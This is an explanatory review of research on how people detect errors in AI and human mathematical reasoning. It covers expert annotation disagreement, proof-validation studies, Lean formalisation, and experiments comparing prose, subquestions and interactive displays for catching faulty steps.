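Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba, published much more detail about disagreement. Their dataset has 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from primary school to olympiad level. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. They only had to find the first error, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

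Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed.

| Problem set | First three experts agreed, solutions with an error | First three experts agreed, solutions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
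| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that stayed in the dataset. The first three experts agreed on a little under half of all solutions, including the discarded ones. Part of the difference between the columns arises because experts who agree that a nine-step solution is wrong can still disagree about which of the nine steps is the first wrong one.

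The same figures give a rough idea of how well one expert does alone. Among the flawed solutions kept in the dataset, about 87% of individual verdicts matched the final label for GSM8K and 79% for Omni-MATH. Both numbers overstate an expert's accuracy, because the hardest cases are missing and the final label is the answer that three of the same experts gave. Nobody planted these errors, so there is no independent record of where they are.

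A correct final answer was weak evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues report that experts found a wrong step in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, but in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answers against a key would miss all of these errors.

More recent datasets use harder problems, and labelling them takes far longer. For *Hard2Verify*, 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, graded the responses and put each one through three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, and the longest response took up to four hours. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. For research-level problems, even gathering the graders takes effort. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson's article in the *Washington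 Post*, reported that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in 2026 to grade AI systems' work on ten problems.

Experts also disagree when they mark whole proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently marked more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any whose scores differed by more than one point. They had a marking scheme for each problem, but could still disagree about proofs that deserved partial credit.

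*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares experts' verdicts with a model's on 600 proofs from six university subjects. The experts and the model agreed 86% of the time. Experts found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs that the model had checked eight times without finding a problem, and in 30% of those where one of the eight checks had raised a problem. The project also records whether two people name the same step and whether they come within one step of each other. The looser measure would count it as near agreement if one person chose step 3 of the cycling solution and another chose step 4, which seems fair.

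One recent practice is to show annotators a model's guess at the first wrong step before they decide, as *AdvancedMathBench* does. The annotators are told not to trust the guess by default, but it may still draw their attention to one step and away from others. Agreement between these experts and the model could therefore look better than it is, because it's hard to know how much of it is independent.

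### Students and mathematicians checking proofs

In the mathematics education paper *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) studied how people check proofs by interviewing eight undergraduates early in a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments, written by other students, for the theorem that for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the arguments is a proof. Of the rest, one is full of algebraic mistakes, one jumps straight from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n", and one more or less proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n².

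After a first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". By the end of a second reading, 26 were correct, but the interviewer, who also taught the course, had been asking questions that sent students back to the text, and students could no longer answer "unsure". The first result is therefore a better guide to how they would do alone, though eight students from one class can't give a precise rate. Weber (2008) reviews further studies and concludes that neither mathematics majors nor mathematics teachers can reliably tell whether an argument is a valid proof.

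The students mostly noticed mistakes within single lines. In the argument full of algebraic mistakes, one line contains four, and most of the students spent a long time trying to make sense of it. But that line has no effect on the argument, because the next one only repeats an assumption from the start. The argument fails because one half of it concludes that n² is a multiple of 3, when it needed to show that n is. Someone who named the line with four mistakes would have correctly identified the first wrong step without explaining why the proof fails.

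The argument for the converse was the hardest to reject. Only two students rejected it on first reading, and four accepted it. Only two students ever pointed out that it proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. This fits with the hesitation of the ProcessBench annotators. It's easier to see that an argument proves the wrong statement if you already know a correct proof.

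In a later eye-tracking experiment, 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians read the same four arguments and two new ones. Three of the six had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these three every time, while the students rejected them 48% of the time. The students also rejected the genuine proof 39% of the time, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling it from the three with clear mistakes.

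One of the new arguments included the claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. The line contains no calculation to redo, so a reader has to ask whether the claim is true.

Eye movements suggest how the mathematicians read differently from the students. Their eyes moved between lines nearly 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, and especially often where the second line needed a reason that the author hadn't given. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas.

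But the mathematicians didn't agree about everything. Five of the 12 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regard as a genuine proof, and five accepted the one with the jump from n² to n. They may have read the jump as a routine use of a familiar fact, that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of its factors. Selden and Selden thought that filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. (The students were stricter here, and only four of the 18 accepted it.)

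Larger studies also suggest that experts disagree mainly about what an author may leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who had accepted the argument usually didn't change their minds after seeing an objection that others had raised. Many of them probably would have if they had simply overlooked a mistake.

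In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, however, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who strongly agreed that the typical ones were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. In published research, the problem is again often a gap. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and reports that referees can disagree about whether an argument is a proof or has substantial holes.

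Outright false statements are therefore the safest errors to use when testing how well people find errors in AI reasoning. If the error is a missing justification, some of the readers' apparent mistakes will just reflect different standards for how much justification a step needs.

### Errors that no single line contains

A local error, such as the bathroom solution's conversion of 120 inches to 12 feet, is visible in one line or two adjacent lines. Other errors are visible only when a reader compares distant parts of an argument, or compares the argument with what it was supposed to show.

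The genuine proof in Selden and Selden's study shows how a reader can overlook a missing case. A number that isn't a multiple of 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. The proof therefore squares 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, and finds that neither result is a multiple of 3. If the second case were left out, checking the remaining lines wouldn't reveal that the proof doesn't cover numbers such as 5. The same problem arises when a subquestion tree leaves out a question.

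It isn't obvious which step is the first wrong one. The conclusion is the first statement that doesn't follow, but the mistake came earlier, where the solution should have listed two cases.

Reading line by line is a poor way to catch such an error, yet most readers seem to do it. Many mathematicians say they skim a proof for its main ideas before they check the details. But the 12 mathematicians in the experiment had used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. The proofs were short, so skimming may not have seemed worthwhile, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no evidence that mathematicians skim research papers first either. Being asked to look for errors also doesn't seem to change how people read. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences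 in eye movements between people reading proofs to check them and people reading to understand them.

### Does a hierarchical layout help?

If readers don't look for the overall plan of a proof, perhaps the author should show it to them, as the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed in 1983. In Leron's structured proofs, the top level gives the main ideas, the next level explains how to carry out each one, and lower levels fill in the details. A short passage between levels, called an elevator, may explain why the proof takes this approach.

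The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later proposed a stricter hierarchy, mainly to prevent mistakes. Every step has a number and its own proof, which the author divides into numbered substeps until each is easy to check. This hierarchy closely resembles a subquestion tree, with statements in place of questions.

In *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, Ayala-Rincón and Silva describe the problem that such formats address. Readers get stuck or can't tell why a step is correct when there is too little detail, and they lose sight of the overall argument when there is too much. A hierarchy could in principle provide both the detail and the overview. Readers would be well placed to notice a missing case at the top level and a slip at the bottom.

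*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested Leron's format with 300 advanced mathematics students from leading US universities. Each student read one of two proofs, in either the usual linear form or the structured one, and then answered questions without looking back at it. One proof used calculus to show that an equation has zero as its only solution. The other showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

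| Question | Calculus proof, linear | Calculus proof, structured | Primes proof, linear | Primes proof, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Transfer the ideas to a new setting | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Say how a claim was justified | 85 | 88 | 54 | 40 |
| Say how a second claim was justified | 85 | 80 | – | – |
| Apply the ideas to a diagram | 69 | 78 | – | – |
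| Apply the ideas to an example | – | – | 91 | 63 |

Only two of the nine differences were statistically significant. Students who read the structured calculus proof were better at recognising a summary, and students who read the structured primes proof were worse at applying it to an example. With nine comparisons, one or two differences this large could easily arise by chance, and the p-values of 0.043 and 0.034 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

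The questions about justification test the skills closest to those a reader needs to find a faulty step, and the structured format had no clear benefit on these questions. A plausible reason is that structured proofs jump around, which nine of the 12 students in the pilot group complained about in interviews. To check a claim at one level, they had to find its proof at another, and by then they had often forgotten what the claim was for. A subquestion tree too big to fit on a screen could cause the same problem.

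Some of the students also read a description of what structured proofs are for. These students liked the format more (33 favourable opinions and 21 unfavourable, compared with 20 and 37 among those who read no description), but they did no better on the questions. Students in all the groups rated their understanding of the proof similarly.

Fuller and colleagues also describe an earlier test of e-proofs, which show a proof on a screen, highlight its logical connections and offer explanations on request. Students who used an e-proof did no better than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and significantly worse than students who saw it in a lecture.

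Neither experiment asked anyone to find a mistake, so the evidence against hierarchical layouts is indirect. The students also had years of practice with linear proofs and only a few minutes with hierarchical ones. A study of secondary-school geometry did test error-finding. Students whose two-column proof display grouped information by the parts of the diagram were significantly better at identifying and correcting mistakes than students with an ordinary two-column proof. Both groups had the steps laid out in columns, so the benefit came from the grouping. The study is good evidence that changing how a proof is displayed can help people find mistakes, but it doesn't show that a hierarchical layout would.

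How people read may matter more than either. In other experiments, students who had learned to explain each line of a proof to themselves did better on comprehension tests. The mathematicians seemed to be doing something similar when they looked back and forth between neighbouring lines.

### Leaving the steps to a computer

In mathematics, people can sometimes avoid looking for the wrong step by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out a case or uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Once it accepts a complete proof, readers no longer need to check the individual steps.

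Lean is harder to use on a solution written in ordinary language, because a person or, more often, a model has to translate it first. *LeanPRM* pairs each written step with a line of Lean and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts that line. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation refers to the theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library doesn't accept. The step therefore gets the label "theorem misapplication", and a reader who trusted the label would look for a mathematical mistake in a correct step.

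Lean's strictness about gaps also creates disagreements with human labels. At three successive points in its training, one version of the LeanPRM checker flagged a step earlier than the experts' first wrong step in 158, 236 and then 379 cases. Its developers suspect that it was often flagging true but unjustified steps, which the experts' instructions allowed, but they haven't checked, so some flags may be false alarms and others real gaps. *FaithSieve* treats the formal checks as evidence about where the first error is, which seems wiser than treating each rejection as proof of an error.

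Even when Lean accepts a whole proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Lean would accept a proof that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n², even if someone had asked for a proof of the converse. Half of Selden and Selden's students initially accepted an argument with much the same fault. Mismatches can also be subtler. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician would expect. The reader also has to check any definitions that the statement relies on.

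A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, since a theorem that takes one line to state may take thousands to prove. But checking the statement requires someone who can read Lean and knows exactly what the theorem was supposed to say. Outside pure mathematics, knowing what it was supposed to say can be the harder requirement. Lean could confirm that a bathroom floor 5 feet wide and 10 feet long covers 50 square feet, but someone would still have to look at the room to see whether it has an alcove.

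## Do readers catch more errors with subquestions than with prose?

No study has shown that readers catch more errors with a list of subquestions than with a paragraph, although the list looks easier to check. The closest test is the six-format experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which plain prose did about as well as subquestions or slightly better. The experiment had only 50 participants, too few to settle which format is better.

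### Six versions of the same problem

Lim and colleagues recruited the participants through announcements in university courses. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the reasoning for problems from three sets: GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) and BBH (puzzles in logic and symbolic reasoning). Each participant worked on one set. In the error-finding part, they saw one problem with its reasoning in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained a planted error. For each version, participants named the step most likely to be wrong, or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell.

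The prose version came from prompting GPT-5 to think step by step, and the subquestions came from least-to-most prompting. In one of that method's worked examples, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The first subquestion is how many apples Anna has (7). The second is how many they have together (12), with a note beside it repeating that Anna has 7.

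The method produces at most six subquestions in sequence, with no branches, so the experiment tells us little about trees.

In plan-and-solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. The remaining formats are a direct answer, several independently written chains of thought (self-consistency), and a general template that the model fills in for the problem (Buffer of Thoughts).

| | False alarms on correct reasoning | Faulty reasoning flagged | Right step named | Votes for most helpful overall | Votes for best support of critical evaluation |
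|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 | 6 |
| Least-to-most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 | 16 |
| Plan-and-solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 | 10 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 | 4 |
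| Buffer of Thoughts | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 | 5 |

The localisation column excludes readers who missed the error or couldn't tell whether there was one. Among all readers shown a planted error, 21 of 24 identified the faulty step with prose (88%), 19 of 26 with least-to-most (73%) and 12 of 24 with plan-and-solve (50%).

### A gap of three people

Lim and colleagues stress that least-to-most had 2.7 times the false alarm rate of prose. But only five people flagged a correct least-to-most trace, and two flagged a correct prose trace. If four people had flagged each, the rates would have been 17% for least-to-most and 15% for prose.

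Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The paper doesn't report this test, but applying it to the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.24 for prose against least-to-most and 0.42 for prose against plan-and-solve. Both are well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test assumes the verdicts are independent, but the same 50 people judged all the formats.

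The signal detection measures show the same pattern. Pooling all the readers, d′ is about 2.8 for prose and 2.2 for least-to-most, so prose readers were better at telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 1.9, so either format could have a large advantage. The leaning, c, is close to zero for prose and −0.3 for least-to-most. If that difference is real, the subquestions made readers a little more inclined to flag reasoning as faulty.

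The study counts "I cannot determine" as flagging an error. Among the faulty traces, three least-to-most readers gave that reply and no prose readers did. If only people who named a step count as having caught the error, the detection rate is still 92% for prose but falls to 81% for least-to-most. The paper doesn't report how many of the false alarms on correct traces were such replies, so some of the five least-to-most readers who raised them may have been confused rather than convinced that anything was wrong.

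### What else differed between the formats

The mix of problem sets differs between formats. For HotPotQA, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the least-to-most and Buffer of Thoughts versions, where they could change a fact without altering the source passages, so every prose trace was correct. If participants were spread evenly over the three sets, about 17 of the 26 correct prose traces came from HotPotQA, probably a much larger share than for least-to-most. This could make prose look better than it is if people raise fewer false alarms on factual questions than on arithmetic and logic. The published error-finding tables combine the three sets, so they can't show whether this happened. Plan-and-solve also had no planted errors in HotPotQA, which makes it easier to compare with prose.

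The researchers also kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. This sensibly prevented differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison, but it probably selected easy problems. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and readers flagged more than 90% of the faulty ones in every format, so there was very little room for one layout to do better than another. Subquestions should help most when the reasoning is long and a reader would otherwise get lost.

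Seeing the same problem in six versions makes the task even easier. By the third or fourth version, a participant may know the solution, or may notice that one version contains a number the others don't. Random ordering keeps this from favoring any one format, but someone reading an ordinary AI answer sees only one version and doesn't get this help.

The wording and length of the reasoning also varied with the prompt, and the type and position of the planted errors may have varied too.

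The strongest result in the study is that plan-and-solve readers had trouble finding the faulty step. Only 12 of 24 found it, compared with 21 of 24 prose readers (p ≈ 0.01), and the two formats had errors in the same problem sets. But each format had only six faulty traces, so about four people saw each one, and two awkward traces could produce most of the gap. For instance, if a wrong figure appeared in the plan and again when the model carried the plan out, readers might reasonably name either place. Another sign that the traces themselves were odd is that none of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan-and-solve trace identified the right type of error, while 10 of 21 did with prose.

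### Did people prefer the wrong format?

Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most. The overall vote is weak evidence for this, because plan-and-solve beat prose by only 13 votes to 11, and least-to-most tied with prose.

Answers to more specific questions were mixed. Sixteen people said prose made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, while 9 chose least-to-most and 6 chose plan-and-solve. Prose was also rated easiest to understand, averaging 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for least-to-most. People's opinions on these points matched the results fairly well. Least-to-most won by 13 votes to 10 as the format that made it easiest to see where reasoning went wrong, and its readers were nearly as good as prose readers at naming the faulty step.

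The clearest mismatch was between readers' confidence and their performance. Sixteen people said plan-and-solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and 15 chose least-to-most. Only four chose prose, although readers raised the fewest false alarms and were best at locating errors with it.

Least-to-most also got the most votes, 16 to prose's 6, for helping people evaluate a solution critically "instead of accepting it without question". The paper contrasts this with the format's high false alarm rate, but the two findings are compatible, because a format that makes people more critical could easily lead them to object to correct reasoning too. The participants may have described their own behaviour accurately, but they had no way of knowing how many of their objections were mistaken.

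An older experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), also illustrates that people's ratings of an AI can be a poor guide to how well they decide. In it, 63% of participants preferred an AI that explained its advice by general rules to one that explained it by examples, and 65% trusted it more.

### Subquestions for fact-checkers

Fact-checking is a more realistic test, because the claims come from outside the laboratory and readers can't solve them with a little arithmetic. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to judge whether 500 claims were true, false or somewhere in between. The crowdworkers used a search engine that blocked fact-checking sites, either alone or with one of three kinds of short background brief: a passage from Wikipedia, the opening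 paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about the people and things in the claim, or about three subquestions with answers.

The subquestions worked best. Compared with the search engine alone, they raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10%, measured against professional fact-checkers' verdicts, and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. The Wikipedia passage didn't improve accuracy. Graduate students who volunteered to check 100 of the claims gained 4% in accuracy with the subquestions and took about 20% less time. Crowdworkers also rated the subquestions helpful twice as often as the passages.

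However, the formats contained different information. One claim was that Social Security, the US public pension system, was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The passage brief was about the influence of a campaigner called Francis Townsend, and the part that the paper prints didn't mention Wisconsin. The subquestion brief included a question about who invented Social Security, and the answer named three political scientists from the university. Anyone would do better with the second brief, and its contents might have helped just as much if they had been written as a paragraph.

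The best briefs also had an advantage because the people who wrote their questions had first read a professional's article on how to check the claim. An AI system that splits up a new problem has no such article. Subquestions written by a model also helped, but less.

The briefs in Fan and colleagues' study didn't include an AI's conclusion for readers to check. The researchers also report overall accuracy without separating true claims from false ones, so the results don't show whether readers caught more false claims or just made fewer mistakes about true ones. The study still suggests a danger, because about 45% of crowdworkers who got the human-written briefs never used the search engine, although accuracy was lower without it.

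*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) did include an AI verdict. Its 233 participants judged ten claims, each of which the AI had split into three smaller statements. For example, it split a claim about a trade agreement into statements that the agreement is a treaty, that it has a certain purpose, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. Readers mark these statements true or false, but they serve much the same purpose as subquestions. The AI gave the wrong verdict on three of the ten claims. Each time, it had split the claim correctly but misjudged one or two of the statements, so a reader could in principle find the error.

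Everyone first judged each claim on their own, using the same Wikipedia documents, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their mind. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the smaller statements with the AI's answers. A third group saw the statements and judged each one themselves before seeing anything else from the AI. The fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was. The detection and false alarm rates below are averages of the published accuracy for each claim.

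| | Wrong AI verdicts rejected | Right AI verdicts rejected | Overall accuracy | Kept a right answer when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 34% | 14% | 71% | 73% |
| Statements with the AI's answers | 24% | 14% | 67% | 47% |
| Readers judge the statements first | 34% | 20% | 66% | 65% |
| Readers also rate the documents | 32% | 26% | 62% | 46% |

Showing the claim split into smaller statements, with the AI's answers to them, made readers less likely to reject wrong verdicts but didn't affect how often they rejected right ones. The harm was clearest when people had the right answer and the AI then contradicted them (last column). They kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the AI's verdict, but 47% if they also saw its answers to the smaller statements, a statistically significant difference.

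Judging the statements first removed most of that harm, but people then rejected more correct verdicts. The group that also rated the documents rejected even more of them and reported significantly more mental effort. Overall accuracy was no higher with any of the three split formats than with the verdict alone.

These results are a warning about subquestions with ready-made answers, but they rest on three misleading claims that varied greatly in difficulty. When people saw only the AI's verdict, 59% rejected its mistake on one claim and 9% on another. The models were also weak by current standards. No group saw the AI's reasoning as prose, so prose might have been at least as persuasive.

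### Leaving the answer to the reader

Asking readers a question they have to answer themselves is a different kind of help from showing them a question with its answer. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested the first kind with 204 participants, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an AI's explanation, and others got a question from the AI. People spotted significantly more of the flawed statements with the question than with either alternative.

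Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, shows one of the items. The statement is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI's question is whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would also fail. This directs the reader to the exact flaw in the argument without giving the answer.

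Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* summarizes the results for one argument, that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. About half of the participants apparently judged it correctly when the AI made a statement, and 70% did when the AI asked whether one aggressive player shows that every player will be aggressive. These figures are second-hand and cover a single item, so they may not be typical. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, the study had 210 participants, and the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

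This format leaves out the answer, and it also differs from a subquestion tree in scope. A tree splits a whole problem into mostly routine questions, whereas Danry and colleagues' system asked one question about one doubtful inference. For the bathroom floor, the equivalent question would be, "If 10 tiles measure 5 feet, can 20 tiles measure 12?" That question would help almost anyone, but a system would ask it only if it had already flagged the conversion as a possible error.

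The AI in the experiment was always right, so the results can't show what happens when it asks about the wrong step. Asking "does it follow?" may also hint that the answer is no. If readers take it that way, they will reject more sound arguments as well as more flawed ones, and the abstract reports an improvement only for the flawed ones. *Questions* (2025), which classifies questions for people who make decisions with a machine's help, treats the broader idea that questions will reduce overreliance as a hypothesis.

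In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested asking people only the subquestions on which a model had low confidence. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, split each problem into about nine subquestions and answered them. People also answered any subquestion on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. This method raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual search questions and 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science.

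The gain on long texts is almost no evidence about readers, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subquestions to a person. The paper also describes an interface that shows people the model's answers before they give their own, but later says that participants worked without viewing them. This inconsistency matters a great deal given He and colleagues' results.

Accuracy didn't improve when the task was to tell whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. The model's subquestions covered what the conversation discussed, such as gardening advice, but again left out a necessary question, whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

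### Why might splitting cause false alarms?

If subquestions do make readers flag more correct reasoning, several explanations are possible, and nobody has tested any of them directly.

The simplest explanation is that a longer list gives readers more to object to. Suppose a reader has the same small chance, q, of mistakenly objecting to each line. The chance of at least one objection in n lines is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With four lines and a q of 2%, this is about 8%, which matches the rate for prose. But six lines would raise it only to 11%, and reaching the 21% rate for least-to-most would take about 12. Since the method allows at most six subquestions, length probably isn't the whole explanation, unless many of the answers contained several steps.

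Readers may also see repetition as an error. Least-to-most traces restate earlier answers, and the last subquestion often repeats the original problem. A reader might reasonably call this irrelevant reasoning, which was one of the error types they could choose. Lim and colleagues asked everyone who flagged a step what was wrong with it, so their data may already show whether this happened.

Readers may also be unable to see why a subquestion is there, but this can't easily explain a difference between subquestions and prose. In a separate part of the study, participants picked the step that introduced an important supporting fact or rule. Their agreement was 0.05 for least-to-most, the lowest of the six formats, and 0.07 for prose, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

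Results from He and colleagues suggest that checking the statements causes the extra false alarms. False alarms didn't rise when people saw the statements with the AI's answers, but they did when people had to judge each statement first. For one true claim, the documents didn't contain enough information to verify one of its three parts, and accuracy fell from 80% with the bare verdict to 50% when people judged the parts themselves. People may reject a right answer because they can't confirm one part of it. But accuracy also fell by 11 points on another true claim with no such gap, so unverifiable parts can't be the only cause.

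### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same reasoning as prose and as a true subquestion tree, and counted how many errors they caught. Zhou and colleagues came close by fixing the content before changing the display, but their structured display was an interactive graph of steps. (The research organisation Ought has worked with trees of claims, but to find out whether a judge can find a flaw without opening the whole tree.)

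The experiment should also include a flat list of subquestions, to show whether any benefit comes from the questions themselves or from arranging them in a tree. Each reader should see only one version of a problem. Half the solutions should be correct, and the faulty ones should include missing questions and both natural and planted mistakes. Some solutions should be long enough that readers could lose track of the reasoning.

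Detecting a difference in false alarm rates between subquestions and prose would take more trials than anyone has run so far. If the true rates were 8% and 21%, as Lim and colleagues' figures suggest, researchers would need readers to judge about 110 correct solutions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 10% and 16.5%, they would need more than 400 in each format.

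## Do graphs, step controls and on-request detail help readers catch errors?

Interactive displays probably help people check short maths solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that readers of a graph, pseudo-code or text with step controls judged more solutions correctly than readers of plain text, and were much better at naming the faulty step. Researchers have also built several views that hide detail until the reader asks for it. People often like these views, but no study has shown that they help readers catch more errors.

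### Four displays of one solution

The four displays share the same content, but the three interactive ones also have a problem summary, colour-coded quantities and step controls.

The stepwise text is prose split into short blocks, which the reader moves through one at a time with forward and back buttons. The pseudo-code version turns each step into a line that defines or updates a variable. The reader can play through the lines as if debugging a program, while a panel tracks the values. The graph has boxes for quantities and connecting lines for operations. For the bathroom floor, lines would run from the 20 tiles and the 6 inches to a length of 120 inches, then to a length in feet, and then to the area.

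Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and dropped four whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400. Each of the remaining 125 used one display, which is about 31 people per display if the groups were roughly equal. Participants checked ten solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, each with four to seven steps. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. The other was correct. For each solution, participants said whether it was right and, if not, typed in the step where it went wrong.

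| | Verdicts that were right | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays helped readers judge answers and locate errors significantly better than plain text did, though the results for stepwise text were only just significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045). No two displays differed significantly in the time readers took. The graph saved about seven seconds on average, but the standard deviation was about 40 seconds.

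### When nine answers in ten are wrong

The first column shows overall accuracy because it includes the verdict on the correct solution, though the abstract calls it an error detection rate. Someone who called all ten solutions wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average graph reader did.

Readers could therefore have reached the graph's 85.6% in very different ways. They were good at telling faulty solutions from correct ones if they flagged 85% of the faulty ones and 9% of the correct ones (a d′ of 2.4), but could barely tell them apart if they flagged 94% of the faulty ones and 90% of the correct ones (a d′ of 0.3).

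The scores limit the possible detection rates, since nine-tenths of each score comes from faulty solutions. Depending on how people judged the correct solution, plain-text readers caught between 71% and 82% of the errors, and graph readers caught between 84% and 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph readers in this sample caught more errors, but perhaps only because they were more willing to call a solution wrong. For the other two displays, the possible range overlaps with the range for plain text.

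The false alarm rates can't settle the question, because each rate is based on only one verdict per person. If six of 31 people had flagged the correct solution, the false alarm rate would be 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 36%. A sample this small could show only a very large difference between two displays.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted everyone to see all nine types of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the session too tiring. But nobody needed to see every type, because the study could have given each person five faulty solutions and five correct ones and rotated the types of error from person to person.

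The localisation results are much better evidence, because readers can't locate an error just by calling every solution wrong. If every plain-text reader who accepted a faulty solution had instead flagged it and picked one of its four or more steps at random, the plain-text localisation rate would have risen by about seven points at most. The graph readers were 19 points ahead. The paper doesn't make clear whether these rates cover all the faulty solutions or only those that readers flagged. If they cover only the flagged ones, the graph's advantage is even larger. So the graph readers were very likely better at finding errors, though they may also have been more suspicious.

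The paper also mistakenly prints the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same figure, so at least two are probably copying errors. The figure most likely belongs to the verdicts. Comparing the graph directly with plain text gives a much stronger result for localisation than for verdicts, so localisation should also have a larger overall statistic. The figure doesn't fit the times either, since no two displays differed significantly in time. This doesn't affect the percentages in the table, but someone should rerun the analysis.

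### The graph or the summary beside it?

The graph scored highest, but not significantly higher than the other two interactive displays. The stepwise text, which is still prose, showed much of the same improvement over plain text. It scored 13 points higher than plain text on localisation and seven points higher on verdicts. The graph scored another six points higher on localisation and five on verdicts.

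A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by adding the summary, colours and step controls to ordinary prose, without drawing a graph. The experiment can't show which of these additions matters, but the summary is a strong candidate. It lists the problem's quantities and their values, so a reader can immediately spot a wrong value in the working and can recalculate the answer without following the model's reasoning.

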